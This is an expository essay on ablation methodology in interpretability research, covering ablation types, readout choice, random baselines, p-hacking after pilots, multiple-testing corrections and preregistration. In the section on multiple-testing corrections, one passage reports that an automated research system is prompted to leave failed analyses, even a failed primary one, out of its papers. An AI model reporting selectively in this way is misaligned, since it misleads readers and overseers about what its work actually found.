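Claims about one head and one feature may be more fragile. In an experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any token. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find out which attention head caused this response, the researcher ablated heads in the same layer and measured the change in the feature's activation.

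| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no head does under mean ablation. The researcher attributed the difference to an artifact of zero ablation, because the model never encountered a head output of exactly zero in training. But the mean came from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals "this word is a repeat" on every sequence, at least part of that signal stays in the mean, and mean ablation can't reveal the effect of that part. Averaging over sequences with and without repetitions would help to separate the two explanations. Ablating head 6 reduced a second feature by about 30% under both methods. The result covers one model and one layer.

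### How the ablation defines the task

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains after a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. The original study of the names task reported that 87% of the logit difference remained for its circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured the same circuit differently.

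| Change to the measurement | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| More prompts behind the mean | Higher |
| Ablating at every token, not just those outside the circuit's stated positions | Lower |
| Ablating connections between components instead of whole components | Higher, with a median well over 100% at the stated positions |

A score over 100% means the isolated circuit favors the right name more strongly than the whole model does. The original study described its circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues point out that the connection-level test, which scored over 100%, fits that description best.

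Miller and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the replacement preserves. One of their examples is a tiny transformer, built directly from a program, that outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". It needs each token's position, which is the same on every prompt, so resample ablation preserves the position information while zero ablation destroys it. The connection that carries this information therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues had scored search methods based on resampling against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit instead, and made every method work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

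For the Dallas question, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include whatever makes the model name a capital at all. Mean ablation over questions about many states suits one who only wants to know how the model picks Austin. Resample ablation also adds wrong information, which can affect the result. On a task with three sports to choose from, mean ablation left accuracy at chance (33%), while resample ablation reduced it to zero.

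Zero ablation can also make a set of heads look sufficient when the set isn't necessary. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, a Llama model kept 69.9% of its accuracy when the researchers zeroed all heads except those chosen by one method. Zeroing only the chosen heads reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads removed some that interfered with the answer.

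Mean ablation over a balanced set of prompts is a reasonable default for questions about a specific answer, with resample ablation as a check on the main result. Researchers should report which prompts went into the mean, how many there were, and whether each token position had its own mean. When prompts differ in length, averaging by position number mixes city names with other words, so it is better to average by role, such as "last token of the city".

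### Features measured at different tokens

Researchers usually ablate a learned feature at the token where it is most active and measure the effect there. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that this undermines comparisons between dictionaries, because the choice of token depends on the dictionary.

If a feature has direction d and activation a at some token, the ablation subtracts its contribution from the residual stream h:

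h ← h − a·d

The readout is the KL divergence of the next-token distribution at the same position. Noël trained six dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and six for Gemma-3-1B. Each model's six dictionaries started from the same initial values, so a given feature number began as the same direction in each, but they differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the text. On average, two dictionaries had the same most active token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random from the tokens where each feature was active would have given 3.5% in Gemma-2-2B, so agreement is above chance, but a feature is usually measured at different tokens in different dictionaries.

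For example, two dictionaries might yield exactly the same effects at any given token, but the effects are measured at token A for the first and at token B for the second.

| Feature | Effect at token A | Effect at token B | First dictionary reports | Second dictionary reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Which feature matters more seems to depend entirely on the dictionary. Statisticians call this an interaction, the variance that remains after accounting for features that have larger effects in every dictionary and dictionaries that have larger effects across all features. Noël measured the interaction as a share of the total variance, first using each dictionary's own tokens and then using the same tokens for all six.

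| Model | Features | Own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Both columns cover the same features, so the choice of token caused nearly all of the apparent disagreement. The method sets negative estimates to zero, so 0.0% means too small to detect. The comparison leaves out features that were never active at the same token in all six dictionaries, and Noël's evidence suggests that position matters even more for those.

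All six dictionaries had fairly strong activations on the shared tokens, which could itself have produced agreement. Noël tested this with a second rule that didn't favor such tokens. The interaction was still 0.0% in Gemma-2-2B but rose to 6.3% in Gemma-3-1B, where only 36 features qualified. The repair is therefore well supported for Gemma-2-2B but only partial for Gemma-3-1B.

A larger text sample doesn't solve the problem. As the sample grew from 96 to 384 to 1,536 sequences, agreement on the most active token in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 13.9% to 10.0%, since more text offers more tokens to choose from. The problem isn't limited to small training runs either. Noël paired similar features from six dictionaries Google released for Gemma-2-2B, and the most active token matched in 30% to 48% of pairs, depending on which two dictionaries were compared. Even among nearly identical features,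 agreement reached only about 60%. Noël couldn't test the repair on these dictionaries because they don't share a starting point. All the evidence comes from Gemma models.

Noël found no way to correct for position after measuring. In an earlier analysis with 96 sequences, differences between tokens for the same feature made up 67.4% of the variance. The token's place in the text and the feature's activation there explained only 0.5% of those differences. Researchers therefore have to measure at the same tokens from the start, preferably several per feature, and report which ones they used. Noël checked five published papers, and the audit table lists only one as reporting its position, which was a single hand-picked token.

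The special token at the start of the text needs separate treatment. Including it lowered the variance explained by one released dictionary from 0.863 to −3.5, which would make a good dictionary look useless.

### Dividing by the size of the intervention

Ablating a strongly active feature changes the residual stream more than ablating a weakly active one. In Noël's data, the median length of the removed vector ranged from 3.6 for the least frequently active tenth of features to 14.8 for the most frequently active tenth. Dividing each effect by this length can reverse a conclusion.

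Noël compared the least frequently active tenth of the features in a trained dictionary with features of similar frequency from an untrained, random dictionary. The result is the median ratio over all pairs of one trained and one random feature.

| Readout | Trained ÷ random | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence ÷ length of removed vector | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

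The trained features had about a third less effect than the random ones before the division and about two thirds more after it. Both rows use the same features, and both intervals exclude 1. Ablating the random features must therefore have removed longer vectors, roughly 2.5 times as long judging from the two ratios.

The raw effect measures how much the model's output depends on what the component actually contributes. The divided effect measures how strongly the output responds to a change of fixed size in the direction of that contribution. Suppose one head writes a vector of length 10 and ablating it lowers the lead of "Austin" by 2, while another writes a vector of length 1 and ablating it lowers the lead by 1. The first head matters more for the answer, although the second has five times the effect per unit of length. Researchers should use the raw effect to find what the answer depends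 on, and the divided effect to compare how sensitive later layers are to different directions or to compare dictionaries whose activations differ in scale.

Noël recommends reporting KL divergence per unit of length, but this doesn't fully remove the influence of size. For a small change to the logits,

KL ≈ ½ × (variance of the logit changes, weighted by the clean probabilities)

Doubling a small intervention therefore quadruples the KL divergence, and dividing by vector length still leaves the larger intervention with twice the score. Taking the square root of the KL divergence before dividing removes this bias for small interventions. In Noël's comparison, this correction would favor the trained features even more, since their vectors were shorter. A logit difference changes roughly in proportion to a small intervention, so it can be divided by vector length directly.

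Dividing by the clean score carries a different risk, because prompts with small clean scores can dominate the average. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and after an ablation it leads by 3 and 1. The average lead falls from 2.05 to 2, so 98% remains. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the circuit for the names task, where averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score than dividing the averages, and some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. It is safer to divide the averages and also show the undivided effect for each prompt.

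### Size of change and rate of change

Noël computed KL divergence, a flip rate and other readouts from the same runs, then checked how well each one tracked alignment. Alignment measures how strongly a feature's direction affects the output logits, excluding any effect through later layers.

| Readout | Rank correlation with alignment |
|---|---|
| KL divergence ÷ length | 0.328 |
| KL divergence | 0.295 |
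| Absolute change in the top token's probability | 0.232 |
| Whether the top token changed | 0.100 |

Measuring importance by KL divergence instead of by counting flips makes its correlation with alignment 3.3 times as high. This doesn't mean that KL divergence showed effects 3.3 times as large.

Saturation of the flip rate would explain the order, but so could the rarity of flips. They occurred in only 1.7% to 11% of cases, and rare events give weaker correlations for statistical reasons alone. Noël acknowledges that these data can't separate the two explanations and suggests a design with flip rates near 50%. Until someone runs that experiment, it is sensible to report both readouts.

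The third row uses absolute changes because ablating the feature raised the top token's probability in 46% of the measurements. With signed changes, the correlation was only 0.022, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that alignment doesn't matter.

### Random components that match

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean-ablating the units most responsive to grammar lowered performance by 7.88%, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82%. Without the random-unit control, the whole 7.88% drop would have seemed to come from disrupting the model's processing of grammar.

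Li and Subramani build this comparison into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy with random set ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / clean accuracy

If clean accuracy is 90%, and accuracy is 80% after ablating the random set and 30% after ablating the circuit, necessity is (80 − 30) / 90, or 56%. Each circuit was chosen on 1,000 prompts and accuracy was measured on 200 others, so prompts that made a component look important by luck couldn't also inflate its measured effect.

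Their random sets matched the circuit in size and component type, but matching the layer as well is better. The circuits lay mostly in later layers, so a random set drawn from the whole model will tend to include more early components, and changes to those pass through more of the model. For a single head in layer 15, the natural controls are the other heads in that layer.

Directions need matching for size. Projecting out a random direction from a vector of 2,560 numbers removes on average only 1/2,560 of its squared length, or about 2% of its length. A direction chosen because it carries "Texas" may remove far more, and the random ablation would then look harmless simply because it did so little. The remedy is a second control that subtracts a vector of the same length as the real ablation, but in a random direction:

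h ← h − |h·d| r, where r is a random direction of length one

This control tests whether any change of that size would do the same damage. Unlike a projection, it adds a new signal to the stream, so it complements the ordinary random projection.

One random set of components isn't enough for a control. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablating random heads lowered GSM8K scores by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. A researcher can ablate 99 random sets and rank the real ablation's effect among theirs. A randomly chosen set would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest effect.

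### Unrelated prompts

Random components and unrelated tasks work best as controls when a researcher combines them, as in this example of falls in logit difference.

| Ablation | Questions about capitals | Questions about opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen head | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Random heads, same layer | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ablating the chosen head has a larger effect than ablating the random ones, by 2.5 on capitals and by 0.4 on opposites, so 2.1 of its effect is specific to capitals. This subtraction makes sense only if both tasks have room to change and similar clean logit differences.

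Li and Subramani report one case that passes such a test. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

### Paired differences and intervals

The analysis should pair each prompt's clean and ablated results. Suppose three prompts have clean logit differences of 1, 4 and 7, and ablated ones of 0.5, 3.4 and 6.6. The effects are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, with an average of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.06. Treating the clean and ablated scores as two separate groups gives the same average effect but a standard error of 2.5, because the standard error then includes the large differences between prompts.

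A researcher can use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval. From 100 prompts, the researcher draws 100 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their effects. After repeating this 10,000 times, the researcher takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. When comparing two ablations or two readouts, the researcher should use the same drawn prompts for both each time, so that the interval describes their difference.

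Prompts that resemble one another shouldn't count as independent. If the 100 prompts cover 25 cities in four wordings each, the researcher should resample cities and keep each city's four wordings together. The unit to resample also depends on the claim. Noël resampled features because the claim concerned features in general. For a claim about how a head affects answers to questions about capitals, the researcher should resample questions. A comparison with random heads should also account for the variation between random draws of heads.

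An effect can vary from prompt to prompt even when the interval around its average is narrow. Miller and colleagues found that the published names circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts, and that faithfulness depended on the order of the two names. A plot of the individual effects reveals this variation, as do separate averages for each type of prompt. It also helps to check how the result changes without the largest value. In one of Noël's comparisons, leaving out one of 240 features cut a ratio of variances from 42.1 to 7.2, while the ratio of medians stayed the same.

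Intervals also can't replace a second, larger sample. Noël withdrew five claims during the project and discarded two further explanations. Explanations that held up on 96 sequences failed on 384, even though the original results were statistically significant and held across subsets of the data. One supposed effect of sample size was a programming error. The two samples shared only 7 of 240 features, so the comparison was between mostly different features. Noël's code now blocks comparisons between results that share fewer than 80% of their features.

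## What goes wrong when the readout is chosen after a pilot

A confidence interval is valid only if the researcher would have calculated the same quantity whatever the data showed. This is hard to guarantee after a pilot, because the researcher can compute a logit difference, a log-probability, a KL divergence and a flip rate from the same ablation runs within seconds, and will naturally want to keep the readout with the clearest effect. That choice makes the effect look larger than it is, even if every readout is sensible and the researcher isn't trying to mislead anyone.

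### The arithmetic of picking the best

If an ablation has no effect, each readout a researcher tries has a 5% chance of reaching p < 0.05. If the readouts vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches it is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with five readouts and 40% with ten.

Choosing the readout with the largest standardized effect in the pilot also biases the estimate upward. Suppose the ablation has no effect on any of five readouts. Each average effect divided by its standard error then has an expected value of zero, but the largest of the five has an expected value of 1.16. In a pilot of 20 prompts where effects have a standard deviation of 1 logit, the standard error is 1/√20 = 0.22 logits, so the expected estimate for the chosen readout is 0.26 logits even though the true effect is zero.

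Adding prompts reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If the researcher adds 80 new prompts to the 20 from the pilot, the excess is 0.26 × 20/100, or about 0.05 logits. With a final standard error of 0.10, this excess raises the chance of a significant effect in the expected direction from 2.5% to about 6%. Leaving out the pilot prompts removes the bias and increases the standard error only to 0.11.

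The inflation also occurs when the effect is real. If all five readouts had a true effect of 0.2 logits, the largest estimate in the pilot would average 0.46. A researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.46 would plan for about 37 prompts. With a true effect of 0.2, the researcher would have only a 23% chance of detecting it with that many prompts, and would need 196 for an 80% chance.

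Real readouts are correlated because they come from the same logits, and this reduces the average excess. If every pair of estimates has correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), because only the variation that the readouts don't share affects which estimate is largest.

| Correlation | At least one of 5 passes | At least one of 10 passes | Excess of the best of 5, in standard errors | Excess of the best of 10, in standard errors |
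|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 40% | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 13% | 17% | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The middle row would describe logit differences between one correct token and several rivals if the ablation changed all the tokens' logits independently and by similar amounts. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated the same practice for comparisons between two groups. The false-positive rate reached roughly 40% with ten uncorrelated outcomes and fell as the correlation between outcomes rose. Larger samples did not lower it. Their software lets researchers simulate other settings.

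Researchers can also use their pilot data to simulate how large the best readout's average effect would look by chance. For each prompt, they toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of its effects on all readouts together. This removes any average effect but keeps the correlations between readouts. They then standardize the new averages, record the largest and repeat the procedure 10,000 times. The share of repetitions in which this largest value is at least as large as the best readout's actual standardized average is a p-value that accounts for choosing the readout after the pilot.

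The coin toss assumes that rises and falls are equally likely when there is no true effect, so it doesn't work for KL divergence, which can't be negative. For such readouts, the researcher can ablate many random components and pick the best readout for each one, just as for the component of interest.

### Why good intentions are not enough

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies a point from psychology to AI: a researcher can get inflated results without consciously looking for them, because so many reasonable analyses are available. If log-probability gives the largest effect in the pilot, the researcher can argue that it is sensitive to damage, and if KL divergence does, that it covers the whole vocabulary. Both arguments are good, but the researcher chooses between them after seeing which readout gave the largest effect.

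Five readouts, three token positions and two replacement values make 30 versions of one experiment. If these were independent, at least one would pass by chance 79% of the time at the 5% significance level. Trying them all takes little effort. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can rerun a released model and revise the analysis immediately and repeatedly.

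Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much explanations can vary with such choices. Mahale compared 15,840 combinations of published settings for finding circuits in GPT-2 Small on the names task, and turned each circuit into a short statement about its main layers and size. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. This fell to 59% when both used the same readout, whereas fixing any other single choice reduced it by at most about 3 percentage points. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behavior in the early layers and the other in the late layers.

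Part of the readout's influence came from a rule that discarded more than half of the combinations. The rule kept almost all of them under one readout and only 22% under another. The study also covers just one small model and one task. Still, a researcher who picked the readout afterwards could have chosen between contradictory explanations.

### What a pilot can settle

A pilot can justify changing the readout if the reason would hold whatever the ablation does to the answer. A researcher can find most such reasons without comparing the clean runs with those where the component of interest is ablated.

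| Problem | How to check it without the contrast |
|---|---|
| Too little range | Compare the clean values with those from the positive control |
| Too much noise | Have the script print the standard deviation of the effects but not their average |
| Broken tokenization | Print the tokens of every correct and rival answer |
| Dead control | Confirm that the control ablation really changed the activation it targets |

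The number of prompts the main run needs depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 1 logit, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 logits requires about 87 prompts. But a pilot of 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate is 1 logit and the effects are roughly normal, the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 1.46, which corresponds to a requirement of 50 to 186 prompts. It is therefore wise to plan for more than 87.

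Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, used a pilot in this limited way. The study tests whether a small model that reads an object's description forms an internal state that predicts the object's name. The pilot used ten items, separate from the 200 in the study, to test the code. The code had to reproduce each model's own log-probabilities to within 0.01, and inserting another item's state had to change the output. The main readout for patching was the log-probability of the whole name, with the first token as a secondary readout. In the first two studies of *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers went further. Until every stage had run, they saw only counts, with no accuracies or scores from the main study.

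Pooling clean and ablated runs in one summary doesn't hide the difference between them. Evans (2007) warns in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed* that even pooled figures can suggest how well a treatment in a clinical trial works. The problem is worse in ablation experiments because the researcher knows the clean result. If clean accuracy is 100% and pooled accuracy over equal numbers of clean and ablated runs is 75%, ablated accuracy must be 50%.

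Researchers can still look at the contrast in a pilot to explore, and many good hypotheses start that way. But the pilot prompts can't then count as evidence for anything the researchers chose because of them.

### When the planned readout is saturated

The hardest case is when the planned readout turns out to be unusable. Suppose the planned readout is the probability of "Austin", and the pilot shows a clean probability of 0.998 on nearly every prompt. An ablation that lowered the log-odds of the answer by 2 would lower its probability by only 1.3 percentage points.

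The argument for replacing the readout is that it would show a small effect almost regardless of what the component does, and readers might take this as evidence that the component is unimportant. The saturation is also visible in the clean runs, so the decision needn't depend on the contrast. For Evans, this independence is the main test of whether a clinical trial may change its primary endpoint, the outcome by which it will be judged. He suggests asking where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim results, and who makes the decision. He thinks a change may even be ethically necessary if new knowledge has made the original outcome uninformative.

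The argument against replacing a saturated readout is that it opens a loophole. A clean probability of 0.998 is plainly saturated, but 0.93 is debatable, and researchers have a reason to look for saturation only when the effect is disappointing. There are also several possible replacements, so a researcher could again pick the one that gives the best result.

Medicine has a well-known dispute of this kind. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* criticizes a seven-year heart trial for changing its primary endpoint 11 months before its expected completion. The original outcome was cardiovascular death or a nonfatal heart attack, and the new one added three events, including hospital admission for heart failure. The 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to make such a change if events were rarer than expected, but the full protocol appeared in the public registry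 only after the change. The paper recommends longer follow-up instead, which preserves the original hypothesis. The equivalent in an ablation study would be to keep the readout and add prompts that the model answers less confidently, although the result would then apply to a different set of prompts.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomized trials, describes another trial in which a masked analysis found fewer deaths than expected. The trial's committee kept death as a primary outcome and added a second one, death or hospital admission for heart disease. The added outcome was already first on the list of secondary outcomes, so the committee had little freedom to pick a favorable one.

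Using fresh prompts and reporting both readouts resolves most of the disagreement. Fresh prompts remove the selection bias, because chance variation in the pilot can't affect them. If the ablation has no effect, the chance that at least one of five independent readouts passes p < 0.05 is 23% on one set of prompts. It falls to 0.6% if the same readout has to pass in the same direction on two independent sets. *Accumulating evidence across studies* argues for getting the same protection by keeping the method fixed across several studies. Reporting the saturated readout next to its replacement lets readers judge the reason for the change.

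New prompts are easy to produce, so a researcher could still keep drawing fresh sets until one works. The report should therefore include the number of sets drawn. Testing on fresh prompts also can't show that the new readout answers the original question.

### A failed rule and a later success

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem twice in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, a study of why rewording a question can make Qwen3-32B answer it incorrectly. One intervention replaced an attention layer's output at the last token of the reworded question with its value from the original question. The reverse intervention put the value from the reworded question into the original. The first rule for success averaged the effects over all reworded questions. In a test on 244 of them, the intervals for all three ways of rewording included zero.

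The exploratory data suggested that the average had mixed effects with opposite signs, because the intervention helped when the rewording had hurt the answer but did harm when the rewording had improved it. Hu and colleagues then wrote a new rule limited to rewordings that had caused an error, froze it and tested it on 250 new questions. The intervention corrected 13 of 27 errors, while random directions of matched size corrected none in 108 attempts. When they repeated the original average on the new questions, its intervals again included zero. The new result is good evidence for the narrower claim, although each kind of rewording had only 6 to 11 errors, below the 20 they had set as a minimum for interpretation.

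In the second case, Hu and colleagues had no fresh data. They asked whether a hint in the prompt affects a model's answer when its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They kept the reasoning fixed, added part of the hint's effect on the activations to a run without the hint, and measured the average log-probability of the hinted answer's tokens. On 25 logic questions, this average rose by 0.0070. They then fixed a rule that required, among other things, a positive average effect on math and health questions. On 82 such questions, the average effect was −0.0022, with a 95% interval from −0.0121 to 0.0099, so the result did not meet the rule.

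In a later analysis, a gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 73 of the 82 questions (89%). Hu and colleagues call this result post hoc and don't count it as passing the original test. They are right to be cautious for two reasons. Predicting a fall every time would have been correct for 55 questions (67%). The gradient also measures how the same readout responds to a very small version of the same intervention, so much of the agreement may only show that the model responds smoothly.

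### A random baseline with the same number of tries

A random baseline needs as many chances to succeed as the real search. In one attempt to extract knowledge from Qwen2.5-1.5B, researchers searched about 396,000 candidate directions for neurons that write common programming idioms. They found neurons that passed their test for all 13 idioms. The random baseline scored zero, but it included only 500 directions.

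The comparison was unfair because the best score tends to rise with the number of candidates, as it does when someone picks the best of five readouts. If scores followed a normal distribution and no neuron were special, the best of 500 would average about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 396,000 about 4.7. When the researchers searched as many random directions as neurons, the neurons' advantage disappeared. They scored between 0.7 and 1.8 times as well as the random directions, which reached the top rank for 11 of the 13 idioms.

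A second apparent success came from a dictionary of 24,576 learned features. The researchers matched 41 of these to categories such as "human", but random directions produced 23 matches under the same test. If each feature had a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck, about 1,200 would pass. The researchers then required each feature to beat the best of 24,576 random directions and made the test stricter in other ways, after which neither the learned features nor the random directions had any matches. Each feature had only about eight usable examples, so the stricter test doesn't prove the features are meaningless.

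### Correcting for several readouts

A researcher who wants to keep several readouts can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems, includes a case in which a supervisor wants to report only the one significant result out of 12 experiments, with p = 0.031. The corrected threshold is 0.05/12 = 0.0042, so the result isn't significant after correction. If there were no true effects, the smallest of 12 independent p-values would be 0.031 or lower 31% of the time.

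Two other corrections are less strict. With five tests, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/5, the second with 0.05 × 2/5 and so on, and treats every result up to the last one that passes as significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
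|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.012 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.020 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.030 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.200 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, which suits a scan of many layers. Cárdenas Piepereit uses it across layers, controls, types of patch and models. Holm is better for a few readouts that might each become the main result. Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when the readouts are strongly correlated, and the coin-toss simulation avoids this.

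Confidence intervals need the same adjustment. Hu and colleagues used 98.33% intervals for three comparisons, because 1 − 0.05/3 = 0.9833. No correction is necessary if the claim requires every readout to pass, because adding readouts can then only make the claim harder to support.

Correcting for multiple tests limits false positives, but it doesn't shrink the inflated estimate for the chosen readout or show readers which analyses failed. *OmniScientist* (2026), an automated research system, is prompted to count and correct for every test, but also to lead with the strongest supported analysis and leave failed ones out of the paper, even a failed primary analysis.

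### Looking at the results more than once

Researchers can also bias a result with a single readout if they keep checking it and stop when it becomes significant. With an ordinary 5% test, checking at five evenly spaced points raises the false-positive rate to about 14%, and checking at ten raises it to about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies one remedy, the confidence sequence, to ablation and patching. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average. The guarantee therefore holds whenever the researcher stops, a property statisticians call anytime validity.

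The simplest version is for scores between 0 and 1. It divides the permitted error δ, here 0.05, among all possible sample sizes n:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

half-width = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n))

The δₙ add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. After 100 prompts, the half-width is 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the equivalent interval at a fixed sample size.

A second version uses imaginary bets to get narrower intervals. For each possible average m, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong. After each score B, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a stake the gambler sets before seeing B. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every m whose gambler has reached 20 units. For example, if m and λ are both 0.5 and every score is 0.9, the money grows by a factor of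 1.2 per prompt and passes 20 units after 17 prompts.

On the names task in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee measured how much of the original behavior returned after patching in a circuit of 13 heads. It took 1,875 samples to show that the average was at least 90% with the simple method, and 102 with the betting method. In a separate test, Asiaee checked the results after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The intervals from both methods still contained the true average at least as often as guaranteed.

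The scores must have fixed limits, but a logit difference has none. Asiaee clips the recovered share to between 0 and 1, which can turn noise into an apparent effect. If two prompts recover −0.5 and 0.5, their true average is 0, but clipping raises it to 0.25. For an ablation with effects in both directions, symmetrical limits are better, such as −10 and 10 logits, rescaled so that an effect of zero becomes 0.5.

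The guarantee covers one readout fixed in advance. The pilot prompts can then count towards the final result, because looking at them requires no extra correction. With five candidate readouts, the researcher can give each a 99% confidence sequence and choose among them at any time. Under the simple method, this widens the intervals after 100 prompts by only about 6%.

A confidence sequence can't show that the readout was a good choice. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version of it after swapping about half of the internal values the simplified version kept. The match between them was 0.674 by prediction agreement and 0.578 by KL divergence with a cut-off. The intervals did not overlap, and a researcher who picked the measure afterwards could have reported either figure with a valid interval.

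## Fixing the readout in advance

Pre-registration keeps the results from influencing the choice of readout. Before the main run, the researcher writes down the hypothesis, the readout and the rule for judging the result, and stores the document somewhere that timestamps it. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper and see which predictions failed, which analyses the researcher added later and what else changed.

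### What a dated plan can prove

A clinical trial can register its plan before any patient has received the treatment, when nobody can know the result. In an ablation study of a public model, the model, prompts and code together determine the result, and running them takes minutes. A researcher could therefore run the experiment first, pick the readout with the largest effect and then register it.

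One way to register a plan is to commit it to Git, a system that records versions of files. But Git takes the date of a commit from the author's own computer, and the author can rewrite the history. Pushing the commit to a public server or depositing the plan with an independent registry gives a date that the author doesn't control. Even a trustworthy date proves only that the plan existed by then, not that nobody had looked at the results.

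Drawing the prompts at random after registration only partly prevents the researcher from tuning the readout. If the plan lists 300 cities and a public lottery later picks 100, the researcher can't tune the readout to those 100 specifically, but could have run all 300 beforehand and so know roughly what result any 100 will give. It is safer to have someone else write the prompts and run the code.

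Another option is to register the study for a model that doesn't exist yet, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes in its title. This is awkward for ablation because a head in layer 15 of Gemma has no counterpart in the next model. The plan would have to specify how to find the head as well as how to test it.

A registration therefore can't stop a dishonest researcher. It protects an honest one from hindsight, and it makes selective reporting easier to spot.

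### The causal claim and its assumptions

A researcher can register a readout in advance that doesn't support the causal claim. Whether it does depends on identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which a measured effect is evidence for a particular causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers should state these assumptions. They checked ten papers and found that none had a section for them, six discussed them in part, and four didn't discuss them at all. Five of the ten treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and another three partly did so.

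In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and, as in the first, found no section on assumptions. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers put a score in place of the assumptions, depending on how their disagreements are resolved. Finding no such section is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). The first audit covered the main text, but only one person coded it and Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so it can't show how common the problem is. Their argument doesn't depend on how common it is, though, because a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

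Three of the assumptions they list apply directly to ablating a head in the Dallas question:

- The replacement removes everything the head contributes about the state. If it doesn't, a small effect may only mean that "Texas" survived the ablation.
- The ablation doesn't activate a backup that hides part of the head's contribution.
- The readout reflects the property in the claim, so a claim about the state needs the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento", not over "Texas".

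For each core assumption, Lin and Liu want a test, an analysis of how the conclusion changes if the assumption is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. A registration is a good place for all three, because the researcher doesn't yet know which assumptions would be convenient.

### A specimen registration

Suppose we chose head 3 in layer 15 of Gemma-3-4B-it after a pilot experiment. The head and the numbers below are invented examples. A registration needs an entry for every row.

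| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Causal claim | Head 3 in layer 15 helps to supply the state when the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and similar prompts. |
| Assumptions | The three above. To test for backups, ablate the head again together with the two heads that ranked next in the pilot. |
| Component | The head's output before the mixing matrix, at the last token of the city. |
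| Replacement and doses | The mean at that position over 200 other prompts, balanced across states. α = 0, 0.5 and 1; the decision uses α = 1. |
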